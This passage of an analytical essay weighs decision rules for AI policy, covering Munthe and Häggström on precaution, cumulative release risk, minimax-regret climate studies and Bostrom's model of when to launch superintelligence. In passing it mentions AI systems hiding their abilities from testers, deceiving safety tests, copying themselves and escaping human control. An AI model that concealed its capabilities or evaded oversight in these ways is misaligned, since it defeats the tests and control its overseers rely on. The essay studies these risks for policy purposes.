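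Munthe reports and answers three replies that Häggström made in a 2016 book. In one, Häggström pointed out that religions make incompatible demands, so the wager doesn't support any one of them. Munthe answers that people can also imagine countless ways for humanity to end, and these don't support any one precaution either. Munthe is right that the dangers can conflict, since superintelligence might destroy humanity or might prevent another disaster from doing so. But an authority that recognizes both possibilities has a reason to compare their probabilities, and therefore a reason not to spend everything on one of them.

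Häggström also argued that the evidence for existential risks is much better than the evidence for hell. Munthe replies that this argument requires a minimum standard of evidence, and that the only basis for setting one is a view about how much time and money an uncertain danger deserves, which is the question he started with. Häggström is more persuasive about whether to start investigating, because one can take the surveyed AI researchers' estimates seriously without an exact cut-off. Munthe is more persuasive about when to stop, since the probability falls if safety research succeeds, and the authority eventually has to decide how low is low enough.

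Häggström's remaining reply was that he and most others want only a moderate effort. Munthe doubts this, because the philosopher Nick Bostrom has called for making existential risk prevention a global priority. Munthe adds that a moderate effort needs its own justification if the harm is as bad as advocates of precaution say.

Häggström's 2025 paper comes closer to Munthe's concern. He calculates that a one-in-a-million chance of killing all eight billion people amounts to 8,000 expected deaths. Adding Bostrom's conservative estimate of 10^16 potential future people raises the figure to 10 billion. He gives the 8,000 serious weight but will not condemn a release on that calculation alone, because multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous losses resembles Pascal's reasoning. He says a risk of 10^−30 would hardly be worth worrying about, so there must be an acceptable level somewhere above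 that, but he doesn't say where.

### A good-enough option

Munthe's first proposed solution is to compare each delay with an option that is already good enough. He imagines ten options for a new technology, from O0, using it immediately, to O9, never using it. The options in between involve spending more and more time and money studying the danger and ways to manage it. Suppose O5 is good enough. Stopping earlier is irresponsible, because a reasonable amount of additional time and money would have allowed a better-informed decision. Going on to O6 or beyond takes more time and money than the authority can easily justify.

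Suppose each step from O1 to O8 adds two years of research on superintelligence under a ban. Under O5, the authority studies the problem for ten years and then decides with the evidence it has, knowing that it could have learned more. O5 ends the studies but doesn't determine the decision, so the authority may still refuse the launch.

The argument depends on what makes O5 good enough. One possible standard is that it be a reasonable compromise among the available options. Munthe rejects that standard because sometimes every option is splendid or every option is poor. If people already lived to 300, a great deal of caution would be justified about a technology that might extend their lives to 400. If they lived to 30, even a compromise between the options might not be good enough. An ultimate harm would also distort any compromise, since it outweighs everything on the other side. He therefore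 prefers an absolute standard, under which a society would not close its public services or neglect drinking water to study a remote danger. He admits he has not worked out what that standard is.

For superintelligence, one candidate is a maximum acceptable risk. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson calls this number a person's "Faust parameter" and sets his own at 2%. He would not halt AI development if the risk of extinction were lower, because AI might save humanity from other dangers. Häggström, who discusses this proposal, does not give his own figure but puts it far below the current risk, which he judges to be in double digits. A limit of 2% is more usable than one in a million, but an authority relying on the 2023 survey would still not have ended a ban, whether it used the median answer or the mean.

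Defining "good enough" by the quality of the evidence might be better. Häggström thinks AI developers should have to show convincingly that the risk is small before they release a system. He also argues that their current tests cannot show this. No finite set of tests covers every situation a system will meet, and a capable system could hide its abilities from the testers. If he is right and nobody finds a better method, an authority that demanded such proof would never lift its ban.

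Asking for the scientists' approval might not help. Physicists on the Manhattan Project studied whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere. In a report dated 1946, they found this very unlikely but still called further work "highly desirable". The project had already tested its bomb in July 1945. In its 2023 report on GPT-4, OpenAI similarly called for further research into whether the model could copy itself and gather resources, but released the model anyway. Scientists can ask for more research at the end of almost any study, so an authority that waited for them to stop asking would never reach a decision.

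Munthe also allows more caution about a new medical treatment when patients already have a decent one. By the same reasoning, progress in narrow AI would justify a longer study of superintelligence.

### Limits set in advance

Munthe slightly prefers the practical solution of setting an investigation's limits before it begins. He thinks people are reluctant to start an ambitious project without a concrete plan, or to end one without a stopping point agreed in advance. He offers no psychological studies and trusts readers to recognize both tendencies. If he is right, a danger that seems to demand unlimited effort may lead people to make none. Because the limits exist to help imperfect people act sensibly, they can be somewhat arbitrary, as long as they work reasonably well.

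This comes closest to an exit condition, and an authority could adopt it immediately by announcing a ten-year research program with a decision at the end. But it doesn't fully answer the original argument. When the ten years are over, the possible harm will be as bad as before, and someone will propose two more years of research. An official who found the case for more research convincing at the start will have no new reason to reject it. The limit will hold only if the authority cannot easily extend it, or if officials accept that an arbitrary limit is better than none.

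### Small risks that add up

The objections so far concern too much caution, but Vredenburgh (2025), in *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, worries about too little. She draws on Johanna Thoma's article *Time for Caution*, which deals with dangers that build up over many decisions. The precautionary principle does not specify whether to judge one decision at a time or a whole series, so anyone applying it has to choose.

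Suppose the authority refuses anything with more than a 10% chance of catastrophe. Developers ask to release a slightly more advanced system with a 1% chance, and the authority agrees. It approves the next one for the same reason. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe in twenty such releases is 1 − 0.99^20, or about 18%. The authority would have rejected the series if anyone had proposed it as a whole. Häggström similarly argues that if every new model from every company is allowed to carry Aaronson's 2% risk, extinction becomes more likely than not after 35 releases.

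The total is lower if the risks are not independent. The twenty systems might share a design that is either safe or dangerous, in which case most of the risk comes with the first release. But Vredenburgh also describes a danger that no single release creates. AI could weaken institutions gradually, just as banks may reduce their cash reserves for years without visible harm until a shock they could once have absorbed brings down the financial system.

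Stopping partway is hard to justify. If each release carries a 1% risk, the eleventh takes the total past a 10% limit, but it is no more dangerous than the tenth. In practice the limit is also vague, so nobody can say which release crosses it. Once ten releases have gone well, their risks are in the past. An authority that looks ahead to the next ten finds a risk of 9.6%, approves them, and can repeat this indefinitely.

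Steel notes that any decision rule might give different answers for a single case and for a general policy, so this isn't a special defect of precaution. That is fair, but a fixed limit on probability is particularly prone to this because it ignores how much benefit each step adds. With the payoffs of the worked example, suppose all twenty releases together bring the benefit of 1, so each adds 0.05. A single release is then worth 0.99 × 0.05 − 0.01 × 9, or about −0.04. An authority using expected value would reject both the single release and the whole series.

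Vredenburgh doubts that politicians will choose to judge the whole series, given how short-sighted they have been about climate change. The alternative is to hope for an accident bad enough to prompt a ban but not to end humanity. She objects that a regulator who kept safety rules weak to allow such an accident would use the victims as a means to an end.

### Judging whole plans

The obvious remedy is to approve plans instead of single releases. A plan would state how many systems developers may release, what tests must come between them, and what would stop the series. If the authority's limit on total risk is 10%, it could approve a plan for five releases at 1% each, which carries a total risk of 4.9%, and reject a plan for twenty, which carries 18%. The plan has to cover every developer, since four companies making five releases each would also reach 18%.

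The authority could limit the total risk from the most advanced systems alone and deduct the estimated risk of each release. It would then not have to assess in advance everything it will ever permit, which Stefánsson considers impossible. Risks already taken would have to count toward the total, because otherwise the authority could start again from zero after every successful plan. Ten safe releases would hardly distinguish a 1% risk per release from a 0.1% risk, since that record is about 90% likely in the first case and 99% likely in the second. Developers will therefore be wrong if they object that such a record shows the danger to be exaggerated, as they probably will.

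Plans should also cover the waiting period, because an authority that judges each yearly renewal of a ban separately can end up with a permanent ban that it would never have approved as a plan.

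## Climate policy chosen by regret across rival models

The danger from climate change is partly irreversible, because the total carbon dioxide people emit largely determines peak warming, which lasts for decades after emissions stop. Climate economists routinely compare whole plans, which are schedules of emission cuts that run for decades or centuries. They use integrated assessment models to weigh the cost of cutting emissions against the damage from warming. Rival models lead to very different schedules, and there is no agreed way to assign probabilities to the models.

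### A hundred models and a hundred schedules

Rennels, Errickson and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions*, used minimax regret to choose among such schedules. They divided a model into four parts and collected rival versions of each from published research:

- five scenarios for population, economic growth and emissions in a world without new climate policy
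- two climate models, which convert emissions into warming
- two versions of the cost of cutting emissions, which differ in whether people can start removing more carbon dioxide than they emit after 2050 or only after 2100
- five damage functions, which convert warming into economic losses

Combining these parts in every possible way gives 100 models. For each model, they calculated the schedule that would be best if that model were correct, which gave 100 candidate schedules running to 2300. They then tested every candidate in every model, measured its regret against that model's best schedule, and chose the candidate whose largest regret was smallest.

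Researchers can estimate some of the uncertain numbers in a climate model from past observations, so Rennels and colleagues averaged over the possible values of those numbers, weighting each by its probability. They used regret only for the choice between models.

The chosen schedule reaches net-zero carbon dioxide emissions in 2050 and removes carbon dioxide from the air afterward. The fastest candidate reaches net zero in 2040, while about 80% of the candidates reach it after 2050 and 30% after 2100. Rennels and colleagues also calculated the schedule with the best average result when all 100 models count as equally likely. That schedule reaches net zero nearly thirty years later than the one chosen by regret.

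Under the regret schedule, peak warming averages 2.2°C across the models and never exceeds 2.6°C. Across all the candidate schedules, it averages 2.6°C and reaches as high as 5°C. Rennels and colleagues give no comparable figures for the averaging schedule and say only that averaging may lead to more emissions and higher temperatures.

### Why cutting too little causes more regret

Rennels and colleagues compared emissions schedules that emitted about 500 billion tonnes of carbon too much with schedules that emitted the same amount too little. That amount is more than forty years of emissions at today's rate. The average regret from emitting too much was about four times as large as from emitting too little, and the largest regret was about fifteen times as large.

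The main reason is a damage function based on a 2015 study by Burke and colleagues. In the other four functions, a hot year reduces that year's output, and the loss does not carry over to later years. In the Burke function, warming changes the rate of economic growth, so losses accumulate. An economy that grows at 1.5% a year instead of 2% is about 39% smaller after a century. If emissions are also high, a slow schedule is extremely costly. An overly fast schedule wastes money, but in these models the waste does not compound in the same way.

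Suppose that in nine models out of ten, fast cuts cost 1 more than slow cuts, while in the tenth, slow cuts cost 5 more than fast ones. With equal weights, the average regret, or extra cost compared with the best choice in each model, is 0.9 for fast cuts and 0.5 for slow cuts, so averaging favors slow cuts. The largest regret is 1 for fast cuts and 5 for slow cuts, so minimax regret favors fast cuts.

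The asymmetry depends on which models are included. The study uses five damage functions, but both of its cost versions come from a single 2016 model. Rennels and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and attribute it to a shortage of suitable cost models. If they had included a model in which rapid emissions cuts slowed growth for decades, the regret from cutting too much could have been far larger, and the chosen schedule might have been slower.

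The decision rule may also explain less of the thirty-year gap than the study suggests. Rennels and colleagues repeated the exercise using the smallest average regret, and the winning schedule again reached zero in 2050. But a schedule's average regret is the average of the best achievable results minus the average of its own results. The first average is the same for every schedule, so ranking by average regret is the same as ranking by average result with equal weights. The study therefore in effect applied one criterion twice and got dates nearly thirty years apart.

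The most likely explanation for the gap is that the average-regret winner had to be one of the 100 candidates, each designed for a single model, while the averaging schedule could follow any feasible path. This restriction, rather than aversion to regret, may account for some or all of the gap. Adding the averaging schedule to the candidates and calculating its largest regret would help settle this, but Rennels and colleagues left it out of that part of the analysis.

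### Earlier regret studies

Economists had applied minimax regret to climate policy before, usually with a single model. The 2025 review *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* describes a 2012 study by Iverson that used DICE, one of the best-known integrated assessment models. Iverson treated three things as deeply uncertain: how much the planet warms in response to carbon dioxide, how much damage the warming does, and how much weight to give the environment compared with growth. According to Rennels and colleagues, he tried only three values for each of the first two. In 2016, Cai and Sanstad applied the rule to uncertainty about how technology for cutting emissions improves, and therefore to the cost of cutting them, which the 2026 study covers only thinly.

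These studies differ mainly in what they treat as uncertain. The clearest example is the discount rate, which determines how much less a future benefit counts than a present one. DeCanio, Manski and Sanstad treated it as uncertain in 2022 and ended up supporting a rate of 2%. Rennels and colleagues chose one set of discounting assumptions and checked that a higher rate did not overturn their main findings. They suspect that a high enough rate would weaken the asymmetry, because most climate damage lies far in the future.

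The discount rate is partly a moral judgment, so including different rates on the list means minimizing regret over ethical mistakes as well as factual ones. An authority deciding whether to ban superintelligence could treat the dispute over *L*, the loss from a catastrophe, in the same way. But the highest value of *L* on the list would then determine the largest regret from permitting superintelligence, much as a single extreme probability estimate can.

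### Robust Decision Making

An authority can also compare plans by robust satisficing, asking how often each one does well enough. This rule underlies Robust Decision Making, a method that analysts at RAND, an American policy research organization, developed around 2000. RAND uses the method for problems such as water supply, energy and coastal protection, where people often disagree about the effects of an action.

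In *Tough enough?*, Mogensen and Thorstad (2020) explain the method through a 2000 study in which Robalino and Lempert asked whether governments should combine a carbon tax with subsidies for energy-efficient technology.

1. They built a computer simulation of people and firms choosing how to use energy.
2. They chose three policies to compare: a tax, a subsidy, and both together.
3. They limited each uncertain number to a plausible range. This left far too many combinations to test, so a search algorithm picked 1,611 to represent them.
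4. They identified the five numbers that mattered most, varied them, and calculated each policy's regret in every resulting future.
5. They looked for the conditions that separated success from failure. The combined policy could beat the tax if buyers had different preferences and if the technology either became more efficient at scale or spread as people learned by using it.

Analysts then search the full set of combinations for counterexamples, revise the policies and repeat. They end up with a description of the circumstances in which each policy fails, which could help an authority write the condition for lifting a ban. If a launch failed only in futures where, say, safety tests miss deliberate deception, the authority could keep the ban until researchers had ruled those futures out.

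Lempert now makes broader claims for this family of methods. In *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* (2025), he argues that analysis based on prediction can undermine trust and lead to worse decisions when surprises are certain, and that testing many models in discussion with the people affected can repair relations between experts, officials and the public. In *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* (2025), he says the goal is to manage uncertainty through the choice of action instead of relying on science to remove it. These claims are hard to test. Mogensen and Thorstad noted in 2020 that the method was too young to have a track record, since the policies it informs take decades to play out. They therefore judged robust satisficing on theoretical grounds.

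### The case for a good-enough option

The philosopher John Broome has advised climate policymakers to make their best guess at the probabilities and maximize expected value. Mogensen and Thorstad mainly object that a policy that is best under that guess may be catastrophic under other probabilities the evidence allows. They object similarly to maxmin expected value and the Hurwicz rule, which consider only the ends of each policy's range of expected values. Suppose two policies do about equally well at both ends, but one does much better in between. These rules could still choose the other for a tiny advantage at one end.

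Under robust satisficing, the authority instead chooses the policy that does acceptably well over the largest part of the range. Mogensen and Thorstad defend this by comparing each probability in the range to a voter. Suppose 60% of the voters prefer the combined climate policy and 40% prefer the tax. If someone replaces the combined policy with two versions that differ only in the size of the subsidy, each gets 30% of the vote and the tax wins. This can't happen under approval voting, where people vote for every option they find acceptable, because most supporters of one version would also approve the other.

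The argument works only if "acceptable" means meeting a fixed standard. RAND analysts usually define it as having small regret, and a policy's regret can change when another option is added. They do so partly because officials don't want to look foolish in hindsight. Mogensen and Thorstad think a fixed standard is especially suitable for global catastrophes. If runaway warming made the planet uninhabitable, regret would be zero if no policy could have prevented it.

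### Two challenges

The first challenge to the rule is that it may depend on hidden probabilities. An authority that wants a policy to be acceptable over "most" of a range has to measure the range somehow. Giving equal weight to equal parts of it looks much like treating every value as equally likely. If the range is 1–30%, that implies an overall probability of 15.5%, and the authority might as well use expected value.

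A defender can reply that none of the values is the "true" probability, so a measure of how many values favor a policy is not a probability. Mogensen and Thorstad are unsure whether this works, particularly because RAND analysts often describe the probabilities as "unknown", which suggests true ones exist. The reply fails when analysts count futures instead of probabilities, because exactly one future will happen.

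The second challenge is to explain why anyone should settle for a good enough policy when a better one is available. The economist Herbert Simon recommended satisficing to people who look at options one at a time and need to know when to stop. In Robust Decision Making, analysts compare policies side by side, so this reason doesn't apply. Mogensen and Thorstad rely on the voting argument instead, but admit that some other voting method might be better than approval voting. They consider this the strongest obstacle to the rule.

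A further difficulty is that, when one option is a safe ban, the decision depends almost entirely on whether the ban is good enough. In the worked example, success was worth 1, catastrophe −9 and the ban 0. Suppose the probability of catastrophe is between 1% and 30%, and "acceptable" means no worse than the ban. Launching is acceptable up to a probability of 10%, or about 31% of the range. The ban is acceptable across the whole range, so the authority keeps it, and better evidence could at most produce a tie. If "acceptable" instead means worth at least 0.5, the ban is never acceptable, while launching is acceptable up to 5%, or about 14% of the range. The authority therefore launches, even though the probability of catastrophe could be as high as 30%.

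### From emission cuts to a launch

Rennels and colleagues traced the largest regrets in their climate study to the damage functions and the economic scenarios, and concluded that research on those would affect their results most. An authority deciding on AI policy could similarly check whether its decision depends most on the reliability of safety tests, the danger of secret projects or the benefits of narrow AI, and then fund research on that question.

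More caution causes less regret in the climate case because estimates of the harm from warming vary much more across the models than estimates of the cost of preventing it. For superintelligence, the benefits lost by waiting are also highly uncertain, so the asymmetry could run in either direction and the climate finding does not automatically carry over.

A government can cut emissions by any amount and adjust the cut every year, so it can choose a middle course such as reaching zero in 2050. Some decisions about AI are similar, including how much computing power to devote to safety research, but launching a system that might escape human control may be all or nothing.

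*Weighing the Risks of Climate Change* (Buchak 2019) helps to explain why attitudes to risk matter most in a single gamble with very high stakes, such as a launch. People offered either $4 or a coin flip for $10 may reasonably choose differently, depending on how much weight they give to the worse outcome. Over a long series of flips, almost everyone would choose the gamble, because it is nearly certain to pay an average of about $5 a flip.

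Buchak's own rule gives extra weight to worse outcomes without ignoring better ones. In one of her examples, a cautious person replaces the probability of the best outcome with its square. For the launch in the worked example, this lowers the break-even probability from 10% to about 5%. She argues that climate policymakers should be cautious in this way because they are choosing for future people whose attitudes to risk they don't know. But her rule requires a single probability, so it doesn't help an authority that has only a range.

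The largest difference from the AI case is that climate models rest on shared physics and researchers can check them against measurements. Rennels and colleagues aligned their two climate models so that both showed 0.87°C of warming for 2006–2015. The damage functions are more controversial, but Burke's, for example, draws on evidence of how temperature has affected past economic output. Nobody has comparable observations of superintelligent systems, so models of a launch could agree or disagree for reasons that have little to do with the real danger.

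### Models for AI policy so far

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) is an integrated assessment model of AI that combines models of AI development, automation and economic growth. Users can change its assumptions and try different policies. It could help estimate the economic benefits of a launch, but a decision about a ban also requires a model of how people might lose control of AI. Researchers have proposed applying Robust Decision Making to AI governance, but this work seems to have got little further than proposals.

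*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* comes closer to searching for the conditions in which a policy fails. It considers a regulator who promises to keep the monthly risk of catastrophe below a ceiling and to delay development by no more than a year. In its scenario, safety research has to reduce the danger from the final system about 57-fold. This would take at least 17.2 months if the research is as productive as assumed, and the regulator has 30. The regulator therefore cannot keep both promises if safety research is less than about 57% as productive as assumed, but nobody has measured how productive it is.

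*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* uses minimax regret to compare 11,804 fixed ways of dividing a developer's computing power among capability research, safety research and customers. It evaluates each one under 13 assumptions about how safety research works, including one in which the research is a quarter as productive as expected. Without any new policy, the risk of catastrophe ranges from 51% to almost 100% across these assumptions.

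In one of its main cases, the rule selects a split of 50% for capability research, 14.5% for safety research and the rest for customers. The risk is then never more than 5.9 percentage points above what a fully informed regulator could achieve with a fixed split. A regulator without full information does almost as well unless safety research also speeds up capability research, which changes how much customers lose under each split.

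The exercise is closer to Iverson's 2012 study than to the comparison of 100 climate models, because all 13 assumptions are variations on one model. The paper presents its inputs as judgments rather than estimates.

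## Bostrom's calculation of when to launch superintelligence

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, starts from the deaths that occur while a ban lasts, about 170,000 a day from all causes. A regulator who looks only at the added risk of catastrophe gives these deaths no weight. Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient, and uses expected value to calculate how much risk the patient should accept. Anyone who defends a long ban on maximin or precautionary grounds needs to answer this calculation.

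He considers only people alive today and measures outcomes in years of life. He assumes they have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence cured aging, their death rate might fall to that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, roughly 0.07% a year, which corresponds to another 1,400 years of life. Suppose a launch kills everyone with probability *x* and otherwise succeeds. It raises life expectancy when

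(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

so *x* must be below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. If success extended the remaining 40 years only to 60, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%.

Both figures follow from the break-even formula in the worked example. Here a success adds 1,360 years per person and a catastrophe takes away 40, so *L* is about one thirty-fourth of *B*, compared with nine times *B* in the worked example. The 97% is so high because Bostrom counts extinction only as the loss of 40 years for each living person. He presents this as a very simple first model and says that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

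### Waiting for a safer launch

An authority can also wait while researchers make the technology safer. In Bostrom's next model, the risk from launching falls by a fixed percentage each year, while about 1 in 40 people die each year until the launch. The table shows how long to wait to maximize expected years of life. The first entry in each cell counts all future years equally, and the second applies a 3% discount rate.

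| Yearly fall in risk | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | now / now | now / now | now / never | now / never |
| 1% | now / now | now / now | now / 29 years | 14 years / 76 years |
| 10% | now / now | 8 months / 2.6 years | 9.4 years / 11.3 years | 13.8 years / 15.8 years |
| 50% | 6.8 months / 7.5 months | 2.6 years / 2.6 years | 3.9 years / 3.9 years | 4.6 years / 4.6 years |
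| 90% | 8 months / 8 months | 1.3 years / 1.3 years | 1.7 years / 1.7 years | 1.9 years / 1.9 years |

Some of these launches are extremely dangerous. If the risk starts at 80% and falls by 1% a year, the calculation without discounting favors waiting fourteen years and then launching with a 69% chance of killing everyone.

Without discounting, a starting risk of 50% justifies the longest wait when research reduces the risk by 10% a year. Much faster progress favors an early launch because most of the danger is gone within a few years. Much slower progress also favors an early launch, because a year's delay hardly reduces the risk and 1 person in 40 dies in the meantime.

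Discounting favors waiting because most of the gain from a successful launch lies centuries away, while the years that a catastrophe would destroy are close. At a discount rate of 3% a year, a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth 32.6 years today, and one of 40 years is worth 18.2. The highest acceptable risk of catastrophe for an immediate launch, compared with never launching, drops from 97% to about 44%. The result depends heavily on the discount rate, as it does in climate policy.

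Two further adjustments partly offset each other. If life after a successful launch is twice as good as life now, the 44% rises to 72%. But few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining years and dying at once, so Bostrom makes each extra year count for less than the one before. With doubled quality of life, a 3% discount rate and a 50% risk that falls by 10% a year, this risk aversion lengthens the wait from 6.7 years to 8.4, and the authority would still launch with about a one-in-five chance of extinction.

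### Pausing with a finished system

Bostrom expects safety research to speed up once developers have the finished system, because they can study it and use it to help with the research. Progress would then slow as they ran out of easy problems. In one scenario, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, 25% a year for the next year and 5% a year for the following five years. The best pause is about four months if the starting risk is 5%, 1.3 years if it is 20% or 50%, and 6.3 years if it is 80%.

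Each of these pauses ends just as research slows down. An authority could make such a slowdown the condition for ending a pause, but the slowdown would not be evidence that the remaining danger is small. In this scenario, the first 1.3 years reduce a 50% risk only to about 26%.

Bostrom's advice is "swift to harbor, slow to berth": developers should build the system quickly, then pause before deploying it fully. This assumes that they can safely hold a finished system while they study it, since in his model an AI catastrophe can happen only at launch. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* drops that assumption and counts the danger that accumulates during the pause. A pause then helps only if it reduces later danger by more than it adds while it lasts. In one case, pausing once AI can automate coding cuts the probability of catastrophe by 60 percentage points, to 15%, and starting the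 pause later does no better. The best time to pause may therefore come well before the system is finished.

### A simpler timing formula

A stripped-down model makes the trade-off easier to see. Suppose that only reaching a successful launch counts. Let *r* be the risk that a launch today would end in catastrophe, and let *s* be the yearly rate at which safety research reduces it. Let *h* be the yearly hazard of waiting, meaning the chance of losing the opportunity for good. (This *h* has nothing to do with the weight in the Hurwicz rule.)

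Losing the opportunity matters only if the launch would have succeeded, so waiting costs *h*(1 − *r*) per year. It gains *sr* per year, because that is how fast the risk is falling. The authority should keep waiting while the gain is larger and launch when the two are equal, which happens at

*r* = *h* / (*h* + *s*).

With *h* = 1% and *s* = 10%, the authority should launch when the risk has fallen to 1/11, or 9.1%. From a starting risk of 30%, that takes about 12 years. Launching then would have about an 81% chance of success, even allowing for an 11% chance of losing the opportunity first, compared with 70% for launching today. Waiting 30 years would cut the launch risk to 1.5%, but the greater chance of losing the opportunity in the meantime would reduce the overall chance of success to 73%.

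Bostrom's own formula approaches this one as the value of life after a successful launch increases, with the death rate and the discount rate together replacing *h*. So even if success were infinitely valuable, there would be a limit to the risk an authority should accept, as long as research was still making the launch safer.

The formula gives a condition for ending research, which partly answers Munthe's worry that a large enough danger would justify endless investigation. As long as waiting carries some fixed danger, research eventually stops being worth the delay. But this depends on treating a permanent ban as no better than extinction. In the worked example, the ban was much better than a catastrophe, and an authority that accepts that ranking could reasonably never launch.

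In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one commenter suspected that repeated delays could also lead to a permanent ban. If the best plan this year is to wait three years, an authority that repeats the calculation next year might again decide to wait three years. This doesn't happen in the simple model, because the threshold stays fixed while the risk moves closer to it, but it could happen if people changed their minds. Bostrom notes that people tend to put off anything frightening once it is imminent, like a swimmer hesitating at the edge of cold water.

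### When nobody knows the inputs

Nobody has measured *r*, *h* or *s*. Changing one input at a time shows how each affects the 12-year example.

| Change to the example | Risk at launch | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| none | 9.1% | 12 years |
| starting risk 60% | 9.1% | 19 years |
| hazard of waiting 3% a year | 23% | 2.6 years |
| safety progress 20% a year | 4.8% | 9 years |
| safety progress 5% a year | 17% | 12 years |
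| safety progress 3% a year | 25% | 6 years |
| safety progress 2% a year | 30% | none |

A higher starting risk delays the launch, and a greater danger from waiting brings it forward. Expecting slow progress in safety research can also bring it forward. If research cuts the risk by only 2% a year, launching is worthwhile at any risk below 33%, so a launch with a 30% risk is already worth making.

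Suppose the authority has only a range for each input: a starting risk of 5–50%, a hazard of waiting of 0.5–3% a year and safety progress of 2–20% a year. Under maxmin expected value, it assumes the highest starting risk, the highest hazard of waiting and the slowest safety progress. The threshold is then 60%, so under a rule that seemed to support keeping the ban, the authority launches immediately, with what it takes to be a 50% chance of catastrophe. An authority that made the most optimistic assumption about every input would wait 3.6 years and launch when the risk had fallen to 2.4%.

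Minimax regret gives a better answer than maximin when the rate of safety progress is uncertain. With the hazard still at 1%, the starting risk at 30%, and safety progress anywhere from 2% to 20% a year, maximin favors an immediate launch, which has a 70% probability of success however productive research is. But if research turns out to be highly productive, that probability is 17 percentage points lower than at the best date. Minimax regret favors waiting about seven years, which is never more than slightly over one point worse than the best date at any rate of progress in that range. This compromise is possible because the authority is choosing a date rather than deciding yes or no.

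In Bostrom's own model with a 3% discount rate, pessimism about research can favor either launching at once or never launching. With a starting risk of 20%, slowing progress from 10% a year to 1% shortens the wait from 2.6 years to nothing. With a starting risk of 50%, the same change lengthens the wait from 11 years to 29. At 0.1% a year it is 142 years, and with no progress superintelligence is never launched. Launching now is as good as never launching when the risk is 44%, so an authority that assumed research was useless would launch at once below that level and never launch above it. The estimates in the 2023 survey of AI researchers fell on both sides of 44%.

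Bostrom deals with an unknown starting risk by using the equal-probability rule, treating seven values between 1% and 99% as equally likely. As usual with this rule, the result depends on which values are listed. His seven average 50%, but without the top two they would average 31%. He then adds safety tests, which a system fails with a probability equal to its current risk, so that the authority can launch early after good results and wait after bad ones. This information makes the authority better off by its own standards, but not necessarily more careful. In one scenario, the tests shorten the average wait from 6.3 years to 4.2 and raise the average risk at launch from 15.4% to 16.9%.

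### Whose deaths count

Most of the harm from waiting in Bostrom's model comes from ordinary deaths, so the best launch date depends on how long a person expects to live without superintelligence. If safety research cuts the risk of catastrophe by 10% a year, his undiscounted formula implies that a person with ten years left should accept a launch at a risk of about 48%, while a person with sixty years left should wait until it falls to about 13%. The sick and the poor also tend to gain more from an early launch, so giving extra weight to the worst-off makes the best date earlier. Bostrom adds that if the people in charge were always fairly young and healthy, each new group could have its own reasons for delay.

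Medical progress without superintelligence would favor a later launch. Bostrom says that if people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would fall by 90% within five years, it might make sense to launch only after 50 years of safety work. This supports the case for a ban that spares narrow AI. One commenter complained that Bostrom never estimates how likely such progress is, even though he admits that it could change his launch dates considerably. The complaint is fair, because most of his tables assume that it won't happen.

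Counting future generations changes the result even more. On this view, *h* should include only events that would deprive humanity of a future, such as extinction in a war or a ban that is never lifted, because deaths from old age don't do that. If the risk of such events is 0.1% a year and safety progress is 10% a year, the threshold falls from 9.1% to about 1%, and the wait starting from a 30% risk grows from 12 years to 34. Bostrom argued in 2003 that very long delays could be justified for the sake of future people if the delays made extinction less likely. He meant to include this perspective in the 2026 paper but left it for later work.

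A commenter who reprogrammed the model tried a milder change, in which living people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of all future generations. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, this change moves the launch from 8 months away to 11 years away. People alive today could still expect about 1,000 years of life, and the risk at launch would be about 6% instead of nearly 19%.

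But concern for the future doesn't always favor a long ban. If each year of waiting carried a 2% chance that the ban would become permanent, *h* would be 2.1% and the threshold would rise to about 17%. Bostrom thinks the danger of a permanent ban is greatest under a tightly enforced international agreement, because development couldn't continue anywhere else. Two people who care equally about future generations could disagree by decades about the launch date because only one trusts governments to lift a ban.

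### Objections and replies

In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström objects strongly to Bostrom's paper. He accuses Bostrom of giving himself deniability, since Bostrom can answer any complaint about recklessness by saying he was only exploring one moral perspective. Häggström thinks researchers are responsible for which perspectives they publish first, and he dreads policymakers taking the results literally.

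Bostrom answered similar complaints in the online discussion. He said he would not defend the interests of existing people as the correct standard or as the one he would endorse overall, but that it may be part of a more plausible view and is worth studying separately. This approach is reasonable in philosophy but less helpful to an authority that has to set a date, because the part he left out can change the answer from months to decades.

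Häggström also objects that the model measures well-being and ignores most of what people want. He suspects that ordinary people would think you were insane if you offered them a life of 1,000 years in exchange for even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in 2030. Jan Kulveit, a commenter, similarly pointed out that people want their children to be happy and the world not to end. Bostrom replied that concern for children favors a later launch but concern for aging parents favors an earlier one, and he thinks the two may roughly cancel out. He conceded that the wish for the world to continue needs a separate analysis.

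Another commenter, Oliver Habryka, argued that by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have risked humanity's survival for a slim chance of immortality. Bostrom answered that governments already spend far more on living citizens than on people in the distant future. Habryka replied that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to extinction. Habryka's argument is stronger, because in the reprogrammed model even a modest concern for the future is enough to delay the launch by a decade.

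Another objection is to how the model adds up lives. In the simplest version, a 97% chance that everyone dies is equivalent to 97% of people dying for certain, provided the survivors get 1,400 years each. Almost everybody would reject the certain deaths, and one commenter argued that the gamble is worse because it may leave nobody to rebuild. Bostrom replied that the simple model shows only when life expectancy rises, and that calling a 97% risk "acceptable" on that basis could be highly misleading. He added that killing people by lottery may be morally different from allowing a technology to develop, even if the expected numbers are the same.

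The model also counts only deaths. Bostrom notes that superintelligence with the wrong goals might not kill everyone, and infers that the tolerable chance of building it could be higher than 97%. But people who survived a permanent loss of control might live in servitude, which several commenters considered worse than death. An authority that defines catastrophe as losing control can't use his thresholds without deciding how bad such a life would be.

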